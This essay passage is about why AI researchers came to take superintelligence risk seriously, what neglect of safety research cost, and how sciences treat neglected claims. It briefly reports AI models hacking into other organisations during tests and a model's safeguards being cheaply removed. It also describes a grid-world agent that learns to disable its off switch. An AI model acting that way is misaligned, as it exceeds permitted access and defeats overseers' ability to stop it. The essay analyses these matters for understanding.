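Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, had no stake in neural networks. In a 2008 blog post, "The Singularity Is Far", he argued that superintelligent machines within a century were possible but less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and that they were no reason to neglect war, poverty or climate change. He debated Yudkowsky on video the next year, so he was familiar with the arguments.

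In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Aaronson announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He said in a lecture that November that researchers need mathematics or experiments to show them when they are wrong. For years he had seen no way to get that feedback on superintelligence. By 2022 there were systems worth studying. One of his first projects was a hidden statistical watermark for text that a language model writes.

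Aaronson was only partly persuaded, though. In "Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?" (March 2023), he wrote that he might accept a 2% chance of catastrophe in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. In terms of the earlier cost-benefit model, he had raised his estimate of $h$, the chance that early work helps, much more than his estimate of $q$, the chance that the claim is right.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, found it more painful to change his mind. In June 2022 he described in *The Economist* how he and a colleague had asked nonsense questions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the system was hollow beneath its flashy surface.

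A year later he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that his core beliefs were collapsing, that he expected machines to surpass people soon, and that he thought about it every day. He had always believed that computers could in principle rival human intelligence, but had thought this was too distant to worry about. Then machines kept doing things he had thought were out of reach, from chess and Go to language.

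Hofstadter's earlier views were less simple than that interview suggests. In a 2019 book, his former student Melanie Mitchell recounts him telling a meeting of Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. He feared that a few shallow tricks might be enough to reproduce the human mind. He was then unimpressed by GPT-3 in 2022 and frightened again in 2023, which would look like a single change of mind if the 2014 meeting were left out.

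### An outsider compares forecasters

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who has never worked in AI, once met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), he recalls thinking, "what a waste of talent". He believed critics who called AI a con, and he expected the bubble to pop.

He changed his mind for two reasons. OpenAI published more than 700 papers on open mathematical problems, which the sceptics he trusted had said could not happen. He also looked at people's past predictions. An engineer, Dan Luu, had checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent AI critic, and found all but one wrong. Meanwhile, Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at a small research nonprofit in 2021, had predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots.

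Bregman's comparison is lopsided because he set one of the least successful sceptics against one of the most successful forecasters of rapid progress. Todd scored forecasts more broadly and found that nearly everyone had expected too little, which supports Bregman on capabilities. But Kokotajlo earned his reputation by predicting what machines would be able to do. That record is weaker evidence about whether they will kill everyone, which is also part of his best-known scenario.

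Bregman's case is partly at odds with the incentives explanation. He had no grant or laboratory to protect, yet he dismissed the subject for years after Hinton and Bengio had stopped.

### People who saw the same machines

Progress in AI did not change every researcher's mind. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, said that getting a computer to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, of at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told *The New Yorker* that the system was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He allowed that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked how one could decide.

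The events of 2026 divided people in the same way. Days after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases. Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded an AI company in the early 1980s, discussed the incidents in Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026) and still thought the alarm was mistaken. LeCun has not changed his mind either. Franzen, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

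Incentives don't fully explain these people's views. One might expect Huang to be dismissive because he sells the chips AI companies need, but Franzen is a journalist with no such stake.

A better guide is which step of the argument each person had rejected. The overall risk by some date, say 2050, is a product:

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{superintelligence}) \times P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{superintelligence})$$

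Suppose two researchers in 2015 both put the chance of superintelligence by 2050 at 5%, and by 2023 both have raised it to 50%. The first thinks, as Hinton did, that people would struggle to control such a machine, and puts the chance of disaster, if one is built, at 30%. That researcher's estimate of the overall risk rises from 1.5% to 15%. The second thinks, as LeCun does, that engineers could build in adequate safeguards, and puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, so the overall estimate rises from 0.005% to 0.05%. Both have learned the same amount from the new AI systems, but only the first now sees enough risk to change position publicly.

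### How the predictions did

The table sets the six cases against the three predictions.

| Who | When they moved | Main reason given | Had machines improved? | Did they have little to lose? | Did an insider persuade them without new evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selman's colleagues | 2009 to about 2014 | Machine perception began to work | Yes | No | Possibly some of them |
| Aaronson | June 2022 | Researchers could finally test ideas about safety | Yes | Yes | No |
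| Bengio | Early 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | Partly: he was a professor, but this was his life's work | Slightly, by 2016 |
| Hinton | Spring 2023 | GPT-4, and how digital minds share knowledge | Yes | Partly: he was 75 and leaving Google | No |
| Hofstadter | Mid-2023 | Machines kept doing what he thought they couldn't | Yes | Partly: no AI job, but his ideas about the mind | No |
| Bregman | By November 2026 | Mathematical results and forecasting records | Yes | Yes | No |

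The filtering prediction fits all six, but some of those fits are weak evidence for it. Machines have improved nearly every year since 2012, so almost any conversion would have followed an improvement. Hinton and Bengio are better evidence than the others because reporters recorded their objections years earlier. Hinton had said the machines were half a century away, and Bengio had said they were far from understanding a paragraph. Both changed their minds when those objections became hard to defend.

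Incentives poorly predict the order in which these people changed their minds. Aaronson did move before the two deep-learning pioneers, but Hofstadter moved after them, and Bregman was last. Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter had different stakes, yet all moved within eight months of ChatGPT's release. If each had been equally likely to move in any month of the nine years after Bostrom's book, the chance of all three doing so in those eight months would be $(8/108)^3$, or about 1 in 2,500. They were not independent, since each could hear what the others were saying, and they are famous partly for changing when they did. Still, a shared cause is much more plausible than career incentives happening to weaken for all three at the same time.

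Restating the case without new evidence has the weakest record of changing researchers' minds, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Field's reading test barely changed opinions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew researchers into safety work without requiring them to accept the larger claim about superintelligence risk. Russell's standing got him a debate, but few researchers visibly changed their minds.

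The famous researchers who changed their minds may also be unrepresentative of the field. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Hinton's warning all came between the two surveys, yet the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both times. The respondents' combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task did change, from 2060 to 2047. Respondents gave the 5% figure on the assumption that such machines would exist, so most of them, like Hinton, seem to have changed their view of how soon the problem would arrive, but not of how bad it would be.

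### Memory, selection and respectability

Researchers who changed their minds tend to describe their earlier views in light of what they now believe. In a June 2025 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said he had been slow to recognise the risk that AI would become smarter than people, which others had seen twenty years earlier. That makes him sound more oblivious in 2015 than he was, given what he told *The New Yorker* about control. In his letter, Bengio likewise leaves out the reasons he gave Knight in 2016, which were better than the word "motivated" implies. Records from the time, where they exist, therefore deserve more weight than these later recollections.

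Selection bias is harder to correct. Reporters around the world interview a Nobel laureate who regrets his life's work, but they don't profile a professor who considered GPT-4 and carried on as before. People who became less worried also get almost no attention, unlike Bengio, who is still campaigning.

The main difficulty in explaining why researchers changed their minds is that AI became more capable at the same time as concern about its risks became more respectable. Deep learning's breakthroughs came in the same few years as Bostrom's book and Musk's funding for AI safety research, and ChatGPT was released a few months before thousands of people signed the pause letter. A researcher who had been privately worried could have spoken up in 2023 because AI had improved or because speaking up was no longer embarrassing.

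The effects of advocacy and technical progress are easier to separate at times when only one of them changed much. Chalmers gave the argument a more respectable form in 2010, before the technical breakthroughs, and AI researchers hardly noticed. GPT-3 was closer to the opposite case in 2020, a large technical advance without a matching public campaign about extinction. In 2022, Krueger was asked whether prominent researchers had become more concerned since 2016, and he said he thought GPT-3 had helped change their views "somewhat".

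## What the neglect cost

Most of the best-known researchers who changed their minds about the risk did so in 2022 or later. By then the field had left the early arguments to a few outsiders for decades, but the delay did harm only if an earlier start would have made a difference. Judging that means asking, for example, what would have changed if AAAI's panel had ended its 2009 meeting by launching a research programme instead of planning to reassure the public. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the most people can have lost so far is preparation for one.

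### How small the effort was

In 2009 the main organisation working on the problem was the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The size of the theft that Karnofsky described implies that the institute had less than $600,000 to spend that year. At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical safety group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had three or four people working on safety, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each.

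AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) relies on funding figures because money is easier to count than people. Spending on AI safety rose from about $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.6 million in 2016. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which draws on a database of 323 events, estimates spending at roughly $40 million for 2019. It also lists $242 million in grants for 2022 and 2023 together, and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026.

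*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It counted work on misalignment and the dangers of the most capable systems as safety research, but not work on fairness or ordinary reliability. It found nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come.

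| Year | Full-time technical safety researchers | Money for AI safety | Share of conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About 5 (a guess) | Under $0.6 million | – |
| 2014 | – | $1.75 million | – |
| 2016 | About 25 (partly a guess) | $6.6 million | – |
| 2019 | – | About $40 million | 0.3% |
| 2022 | About 300 | About $120 million | – |
| 2025 | About 600 | About $130 million | – |
| 2026 | – | – | 8.3% |

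The money column mixes one charity's budget, estimates of the whole field's spending and, for the last two entries, yearly averages of known grants. Those averages leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The headcounts for 2022 and 2025 include only people at organisations known for safety work and are probably too low. The 2025 count includes 10 people at one Berkeley centre, but a researcher there put the real number at about 18.

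The share of papers about safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) classed 5% of the AI papers published by American authors between 2017 and 2021 as safety research, and 1% of those by Chinese authors. The American share is about seventeen times the conference figure for 2019. ETO had to write its own definition because, as its *How we define AI safety tools* explains, nobody had agreed on one.

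By any of these measures, the effort was tiny in 2009 and is still small. But that is a loss only if a larger effort would have achieved something.

### Ord on when to start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explained why starting sooner isn't always better. He argued that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that a different risk was worse, or that regulation mattered more. Mainstream researchers might have done the same work anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

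Other work is worth more the earlier it happens. A movement heading in the wrong direction saves more effort if it changes course early. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner. Growth has the largest effect, because recruits can recruit others. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Steady growth could produce a multiple of about that size, since anything that grows by 20% a year is about 95 times larger after 25 years.

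Ord gave one reason to begin technical research early too. Some research has to happen in sequence, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding people later won't make up for a late start. He was least certain about this effect. He also allowed for some early technical work to find out whether a risk is credible, or to make the subject respectable enough for academics to join.

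So Ord would have agreed with the researchers in 2016 who thought it too early for most technical work, but his argument doesn't justify skipping the groundwork. In 2009, a few professors could have trained students in the subject and found out which questions they could study. The AAAI panel proposed roughly that, but nobody organised it.

Ord's advice also depended on how soon human-level AI would arrive. He cited median expert guesses of 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance of it, and recommended leaving most of the specific research until after the next decade. Twelve years later, AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. Anyone who followed the advice closely had less time for the postponed research than Ord expected.

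### Adding up the researcher-years

A rough calculation shows how much research an earlier start might have added. The table lists 5 researchers in 2009, 25 in 2016 and 300 in 2022. If their number grew at a steady rate between those years, they did about 900 researcher-years of work from 2009 to 2022, a third of it in 2022 alone.

Between 2016 and 2022 the headcount grew by about 51% a year. If growth at that rate had started in 2009, from the same five people, the total would have been

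$$5 \times \left(1 + 1.513 + 1.513^2 + \dots + 1.513^{13}\right) \approx 3{,}200.$$

Without the neglect, the field would have had about 1,100 researchers in 2022 instead of 300, and people would have done 2,300 more researcher-years of work. But much of the extra work would have come before anyone knew that the most capable AI would be a very large neural network trained on text, and some of it would have been useless.

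| Share of the extra work that carries over to deep learning | Useful researcher-years gained | Time the 600 researchers of 2025 would need to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 5 months |
| 50% | 1,150 | 23 months |

If 10% of the work carries over, the field lost less than half a year of work at its 2025 size, which it could make up by hiring. If 50% carries over, it lost nearly two years, which could matter a lot if superintelligence is close. The headcounts are also uncertain, and starting with three people in 2009 instead of five would cut the gain by more than half. But the share that carries over makes a bigger difference, and there is some evidence about it.

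### What became of the early research

In 2013 MIRI turned to what people now call agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. *A genealogy of AI safety* classes this as a direction that faded. Donors lost interest once large neural networks became the main concern, and in 2024 MIRI gave up research to work on communications and policy. Only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count are about agent foundations, though this understates how much of the work survives because people in the area often publish elsewhere. Broad philosophical work on humanity's long-term risks shrank too, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in 2024.

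Reward modelling, in which a system uses people's judgements to learn what they want, did far better. It grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano and Amodei helped to develop. By the genealogy's count, papers on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time RLHF was standard practice.

The useful work was possible by 2009, since some of it had already begun. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, described a program that learned to play Tetris from a person's approval or disapproval. Stone sat on the AAAI panel. In June 2009 Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues in Montreal published a way to see what a unit inside a neural network responds to. This was an early example of interpretability research, which is now the largest topic in the conference count, with 657 papers.

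These examples support both a high share and a low one. They suggest that machine-learning researchers who took the risk seriously in 2009 would have found work to do that still matters. But Knox, Stone and Bengio's group did their work without any thought of superintelligence, so it belongs with what Ord says would have happened anyway. The risk arguments themselves inspired mostly theory before 2015, and little of it carried over. For that period, a share of 10% looks closer to the truth than 50%.

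The share should be higher for later years. Nearly three-quarters of the extra researcher-years in the calculation fall between 2020 and 2022, when researchers could study GPT-3 and its successors. But those extra researcher-years depend on the field growing by half every year from 2009, which probably wasn't possible. Deep learning's successes and a large donor supported the field's actual growth after 2016. *Timeline of AI safety* dates Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a focus area to that year. Michie had neither form of support when he tried to build a community in the 1970s, and he ended up corresponding with a banker. A loss of several months of present-day research seems more likely than a loss of two years.

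### Standards, inspectors and access

Ord's argument suggests that the larger loss may have been the institutions that weren't built early. A government can use trained inspectors, or a law that gives them access, whatever kind of AI arrives, so these were better to develop early than a theory about a particular machine.

Safety commitments, grants for testing and policy staff came very late. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. There, 27 countries and the European Union also agreed for the first time to develop common thresholds for severe risks. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists no grants specifically for testing models for dangerous capabilities before 2024 and almost $97 million since, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. About 100 people worked on AI safety outside technical research in 2022, mostly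 on policy and advocacy, and about 500 did in 2025. Around 50 of the 500 were at the European AI Office and 10 at the US government's centre for AI standards, which are small teams to oversee an industry that signs computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that the assessment of these systems is still immature. In February 2026 the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The nonprofit METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

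In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they wrote that the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

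The conditions of the review matter almost as much as its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. METR's staff had much better access for their later assessment of acceleration, but Anthropic heavily redacted it. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the usual practice is to assess a single model when a company releases it. METR thinks assessing a whole company at intervals is more promising. An assessment tied to a release can miss a model that a company uses only internally.

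The conference papers only partly support the common claim that safety expertise has become concentrated in the companies. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so together they account for at most about a tenth of the total. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no link to a known safety organisation. Access is much more concentrated, because outsiders can study the strongest models and the records of how staff use them only on a company's terms.

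If AI researchers had engaged with the arguments in 2009, there might have been a generation of officials who knew the subject, and perhaps a custom of outside inspection before much money was at stake. Inspection would have been easier to establish at a few university laboratories than at companies preparing to sell shares. Early engagement could not have produced thresholds for models that nobody had imagined, and lawmakers might equally have ignored the subject until ChatGPT, as they ignored most of what AI researchers said before then.

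### The companies that listened

All of this assumes that more attention would have helped. It might instead have brought the danger closer, since some of the people who took the early risk arguments most seriously went on to build AI.

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The next year he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's annual summit. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December. In 2023 Altman wrote, somewhat mischievously,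 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate work on general AI, by getting people like Altman interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding.

Donors worried about the risk helped too. Open Philanthropy gave $43.2 million to technical safety in 2017, about 70% of it in a single $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has turned this reasoning into a strategy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the campaigner Nathan Calvin. Amodei argues for a "race to the top", in which a company shows it can build the technology responsibly and so raises the standard for its rivals. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Calvin's complaints include $500 billion in deals for computing power, which Amodei regards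 as ordinary business.

It is hard to say how much the companies sped up AI development. Hinton's group in Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither advance depended on anyone's fear of superintelligence, and Google would have pursued AI without DeepMind. But OpenAI was the company that bet on making language models very large and then released ChatGPT, and without OpenAI the race might well have started some years later.

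This history is also an odd reason to favor neglect. Entrepreneurs and investors heard the warnings while most academics were ignoring them, and some concluded that they had better build superintelligence first. If professors had taken up the question in 2009, more people could have suggested a different conclusion, though the professors might also have founded more AI companies.

### Nielsen's case against alignment work

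Michael Nielsen, a scientist known for his work on quantum computing, thinks alignment research itself can make things worse. In *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025), he argues that a superintelligence would understand the world deeply enough to find cheap ways of causing mass death, such as an engineered virus. He locates the danger in the existence of this power, since people could misuse a perfectly obedient machine and a disobedient one could act on its own.

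From this, Nielsen argues that making AI obedient makes it easier to sell without making it safe. His main example is RLHF. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most quickly adopted products in history. Its success then set off a race backed by enormous sums of money. The safeguards also don't stay in place, because armies, intelligence agencies and criminals can adapt the same techniques to their own ends. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose team spent a few hundred dollars to remove an open model's safeguards against helping with dangerous pathogens.

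Nielsen calls alignment "a form of market-supplied safety". He argues that companies pay for it because customers want it, so it dominates the subject, while nobody pays enough for what markets don't supply, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies. He even says that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he adds that he desperately hopes he is wrong.

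If Nielsen is right, the neglect may have been a net gain for research, although the calculation of researcher-years shows a loss. Learning from human feedback, the early work that most plausibly carried over, also helped to start the race. On the 10% assumption, the extra research was equal to five months of the field's work in 2025, so an earlier start would have been a net loss for research if it had also brought superintelligence forward by more than five months. On the 50% assumption, the threshold is 23 months.

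The objection has limits. Knox and Stone's Tetris program suggests that somebody would eventually have trained chatbots on human feedback, whether or not they worried about extinction. Agent foundations can hardly have sped anything up, since no company found a use for it. Nielsen does not object to early attention itself. He wants more work on governance and on defences outside the companies, which is close to what Ord thought people should build first. He admits he does not know whether this strategy can succeed.

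### Present harms

Many researchers in AI ethics think the world has given superintelligence too much attention, and that the real harm was to people whom AI was already hurting. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, responded to the open letter that called for a pause. They argued that talk of hypothetical machine minds distracted from exploited workers, the mass taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Lawmakers have limited time, and the hours they spend on extinction leave fewer for problems such as a welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits.

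This cannot have done much harm before 2015. The whole safety field spent $1.75 million in 2014, and donors who gave because they feared extinction might not have funded work on biased software instead. The charge is more serious after 2022, when heads of government began holding summits on catastrophic risk.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that AI companies' research neglects the harms AI does once people are using it, and that the companies now leave work on ethics and bias to academics. But fear of superintelligence may not be the reason. Nielsen's explanation fits at least as well: alignment makes a better product, while a study showing that the product treats some customers unfairly is mostly a liability.

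The two camps have also made little use of each other's work. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and ethics found that researchers work mostly within their own camp, with only fragile links between the two. Earlier attention from mainstream researchers might have prevented some of this separation, since AAAI's panel discussed legal liability and privacy at the same meeting as loss of control. Researchers in both camps now ask the companies for much the same thing, even though their fields developed separately. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* calls for standard ways for outsiders to study AI systems in use, probably with legal protection for those who do, and both would have helped METR's reviewers.

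## How fields find important claims they have neglected

AI researchers could have avoided the delay only if someone in 2009 had been able to distinguish the arguments about superintelligence from the many bad arguments that reach a field from outside. Other sciences have also ignored ideas that turned out to be right, and several scholars have tried to explain why. Their explanations work fairly well in hindsight, but are less helpful to a researcher deciding which odd claim deserves a month of work.

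### Resisted, premature and postmature

Bernard Barber, an American sociologist, started the modern discussion in 1961 with an article in *Science*. People had usually blamed churches and ideologies for resistance to discoveries, and Barber pointed out that scientists resist them too. They do so because a new idea contradicts an accepted theory, because they distrust its methods, because it comes from another speciality, or because its author is a nobody. One of his stories is about the physicist Lord Rayleigh. A paper of his once reached a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science without his name on it. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. (Rayleigh's son wrote the paper on hydrogen atoms that Polanyi's colleagues didn't bother to check, so the name did not always help.)

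Nearly everything on Barber's list happened to the early risk arguments, but the same things happen to designs for perpetual-motion machines. Barber collected cases in which scientists had resisted something true, so nobody can use his list to tell whether a particular act of resistance is a mistake.

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria. Geneticists discussed the result, but most thought DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, so they couldn't see how it could carry information. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing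 mention. Chemists then found that the composition of DNA varies between species, and when another experiment in 1952 pointed to DNA as the hereditary material, geneticists accepted the conclusion almost at once.

A claim is premature if it can't be connected to accepted knowledge in a few simple steps, and much of the early case for superintelligence risk fits that description. In 2009, nobody could get from a spam filter to a machine that resists shutdown in a few simple steps. Scott Aaronson knew the arguments for more than a decade but took up the subject only when there were systems he could study. But Omohundro's argument did follow in a few steps from expected utility, which was textbook material in economics. Whether it was premature therefore depends on whether accepted knowledge includes economics or only AI research.

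Stent believed that scientists could apply his criterion to the present as well as the past. He applied it to extrasensory perception and to reports that animals could acquire memories by being injected with tissue from other animals. He called the memory theory premature "whether true or false", and saw no point in neurophysiologists checking the experiments. According to *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later UC Press volume on his idea, he thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore such claims. His criterion therefore identifies claims that a field cannot yet use, and it groups Avery's work on DNA with extrasensory perception.

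Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, disagreed with Stent's claim that people could recognise a premature discovery in advance. They were more interested in "postmature" discoveries, which scientists could have made much sooner. A discovery is postmature if scientists already had the techniques for it, would have understood the result, and would have seen why it mattered.

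Joshua Lederberg and his co-author used his own discovery as their example. In 1946 he and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria can exchange genes, a kind of sex, although the experiment had been feasible in principle since 1908. Bacteriologists classified bacteria as "fission fungi", a name that implied they reproduced only by dividing. They also regarded experiments on bacterial variation as error-prone and disreputable, because contamination had ruined so many of them. Most bacteriologists worked on disease, while geneticists worked on larger organisms, so neither group took up the question. Lederberg had an obvious interest in presenting his discovery as overdue, but he and his co-author checked his memories against documents from the time.

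This account fits research on AI safety better than it fits the risk argument itself. One of DeepMind's 2017 grid worlds contains a button that disables the off switch, and a program that learns from rewards can learn to press it because doing so earns more reward. A graduate student could have built that world in the late 1990s with textbook methods, and any AI researcher would have understood the result. It is less clear that anyone would have seen why it mattered. Most researchers at the time would probably have seen a toy program maximizing its reward. The reasons for the delay also fit this account, since failed forecasts had made human-level AI a disreputable topic and no discipline was responsible for studying what goals such a machine would have.

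All of these writers had findings in mind, whereas the early arguments about superintelligence risk are forecasts. Avery's finding that DNA carries heredity was just as true and nearly as useful eight years later, but a warning becomes less useful as the danger gets closer. People can also make a warning false by acting on it, and the person who gave it may then look like an alarmist. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it is too early to count the arguments as neglected truths.

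### Drift, ulcers, gene splicing and cold fusion

Four well-known cases show how differently a field can treat a startling claim.

| Claim | What people knew at first | Who objected, and why | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continents move (1912) | Coastlines, fossils and rocks match across the Atlantic | Geophysicists: no known force was strong enough | Magnetic patterns in the sea floor, in the 1960s |
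| Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers (1983) | Most ulcer patients had the same bacterium | Stomach specialists: acid causes ulcers, and the bacteria might come later | Trials in which antibiotics stopped ulcers returning |
| Spliced DNA might create dangerous microbes (1974) | Biologists could put a tumour virus's genes into gut bacteria | Some molecular biologists: the danger was hypothetical and rules would stifle research | Safety experiments, and years of work without known harm |
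| Fusion can happen in a jar at room temperature (1989) | Two chemists measured unexplained heat | Physicists: the neutrons were missing | Failed attempts to repeat it, within months |
| Superintelligence could escape control | An argument about goals, and no such machine | AI researchers: too distant and too speculative | Nothing yet |

Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, was a meteorologist, and some of his details were badly wrong. He thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, when the true figure is about two centimetres. The physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent. His calculation refuted Wegener's explanation of the movement but left the matching fossils and rocks on separate continents unexplained. Most geologists accepted that continents move only about fifty years after Wegener proposed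 it, when surveys of the ocean floor provided new evidence.

The ulcer case took roughly a decade to settle. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, reported the bacterium in 1983. The next year Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Specialists reasonably objected that the bacterium might have infected stomachs that were already damaged, although people often tell the story as one of a closed-minded profession. It took trials to settle this, and an American government panel recommended antibiotics in 1994, soon after the strongest trials.

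Biologists acted on the warning about spliced DNA unusually fast. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford postponed a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, after colleagues objected. In 1974 he and other leading biologists publicly asked researchers to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to resume the experiments under rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Lederberg was among those who objected to the rules, fearing that they would become law.

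Berg's warning had advantages that the AI arguments lacked. It came from the people doing the work, it named particular experiments, and biologists could heed it by giving up months of research rather than their careers. AI researchers in 2009 had no experiment to postpone. Early action also doesn't show that a warning was right, since most biologists later concluded that the danger from these experiments was small, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years.

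Martin Fleischmann, who claimed with Stanley Pons to have achieved cold fusion, easily got attention because he was a Fellow of the Royal Society. Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment. Ordinary fusion on the scale the two chemists claimed would have released enough neutrons to kill the people running it, but they were unharmed. Physicists rejected the claim after testing it, whereas Polanyi's colleagues dismissed Rayleigh's claim about hydrogen atoms without testing it.

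How long each dispute lasted depended mostly on how soon somebody could run a decisive test. Reputation mattered less, since the celebrated chemist lost in months and the two little-known doctors won in about ten years. Nobody could soon settle the AI arguments this way, because the decisive test of whether people can control a superintelligence is to build one.

### The outsiders who were wrong

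Advocates of neglected ideas often cite Wegener, Marshall and other people whom experts wrongly dismissed, but leave out everyone whom experts dismissed correctly. For *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, researchers contacted dozens of well-qualified scientists who question established physics theories. Some of these scientists pay for their own research and publish in alternative journals. Many resemble Wegener and Marshall in their training, their persistence and their trouble getting a hearing.

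Suppose that a field rejects 1,000 radical claims over fifty years and that five turn out to be right. Anyone can write an inspiring book about the five, but a new rejected claim still has only a 0.5% chance of joining them. To do better, a researcher needs a trait that is more common among the right claims than among the wrong ones. Suppose that 80% of the right claims have some such trait, and 20% of the wrong ones. It picks out 4 right claims and 199 wrong ones, so the chance that a claim with the trait is right is

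$$\frac{4}{4 + 199} \approx 2\%.$$

Only about 2% of the 203 claims are right, but examining just those reduces the work needed to find each right claim. At six researcher-months per claim, examining all 1,000 takes 100 years of one person's work for each right claim found. Examining only the 203 takes about 25 years for each, but misses one of the five right claims.

The four cases suggest that a dismissed claim may deserve a closer look if its critics haven't shown that a prediction failed. Wegener's critics showed that he had not found what moved the continents, while the critics of cold fusion showed that an expected consequence was missing, which is much more damaging to a claim. By this measure the early risk arguments deserved a closer look, since most critics called them remote or speculative and few pointed to a failed prediction. Good's dates were wrong, but the argument doesn't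 depend on them. However, Wegener also had fossils and rocks that his opponents struggled to explain, and Omohundro had nothing comparable. Four cases chosen with hindsight also can't establish that this test is reliable.

### When a star scientist dies

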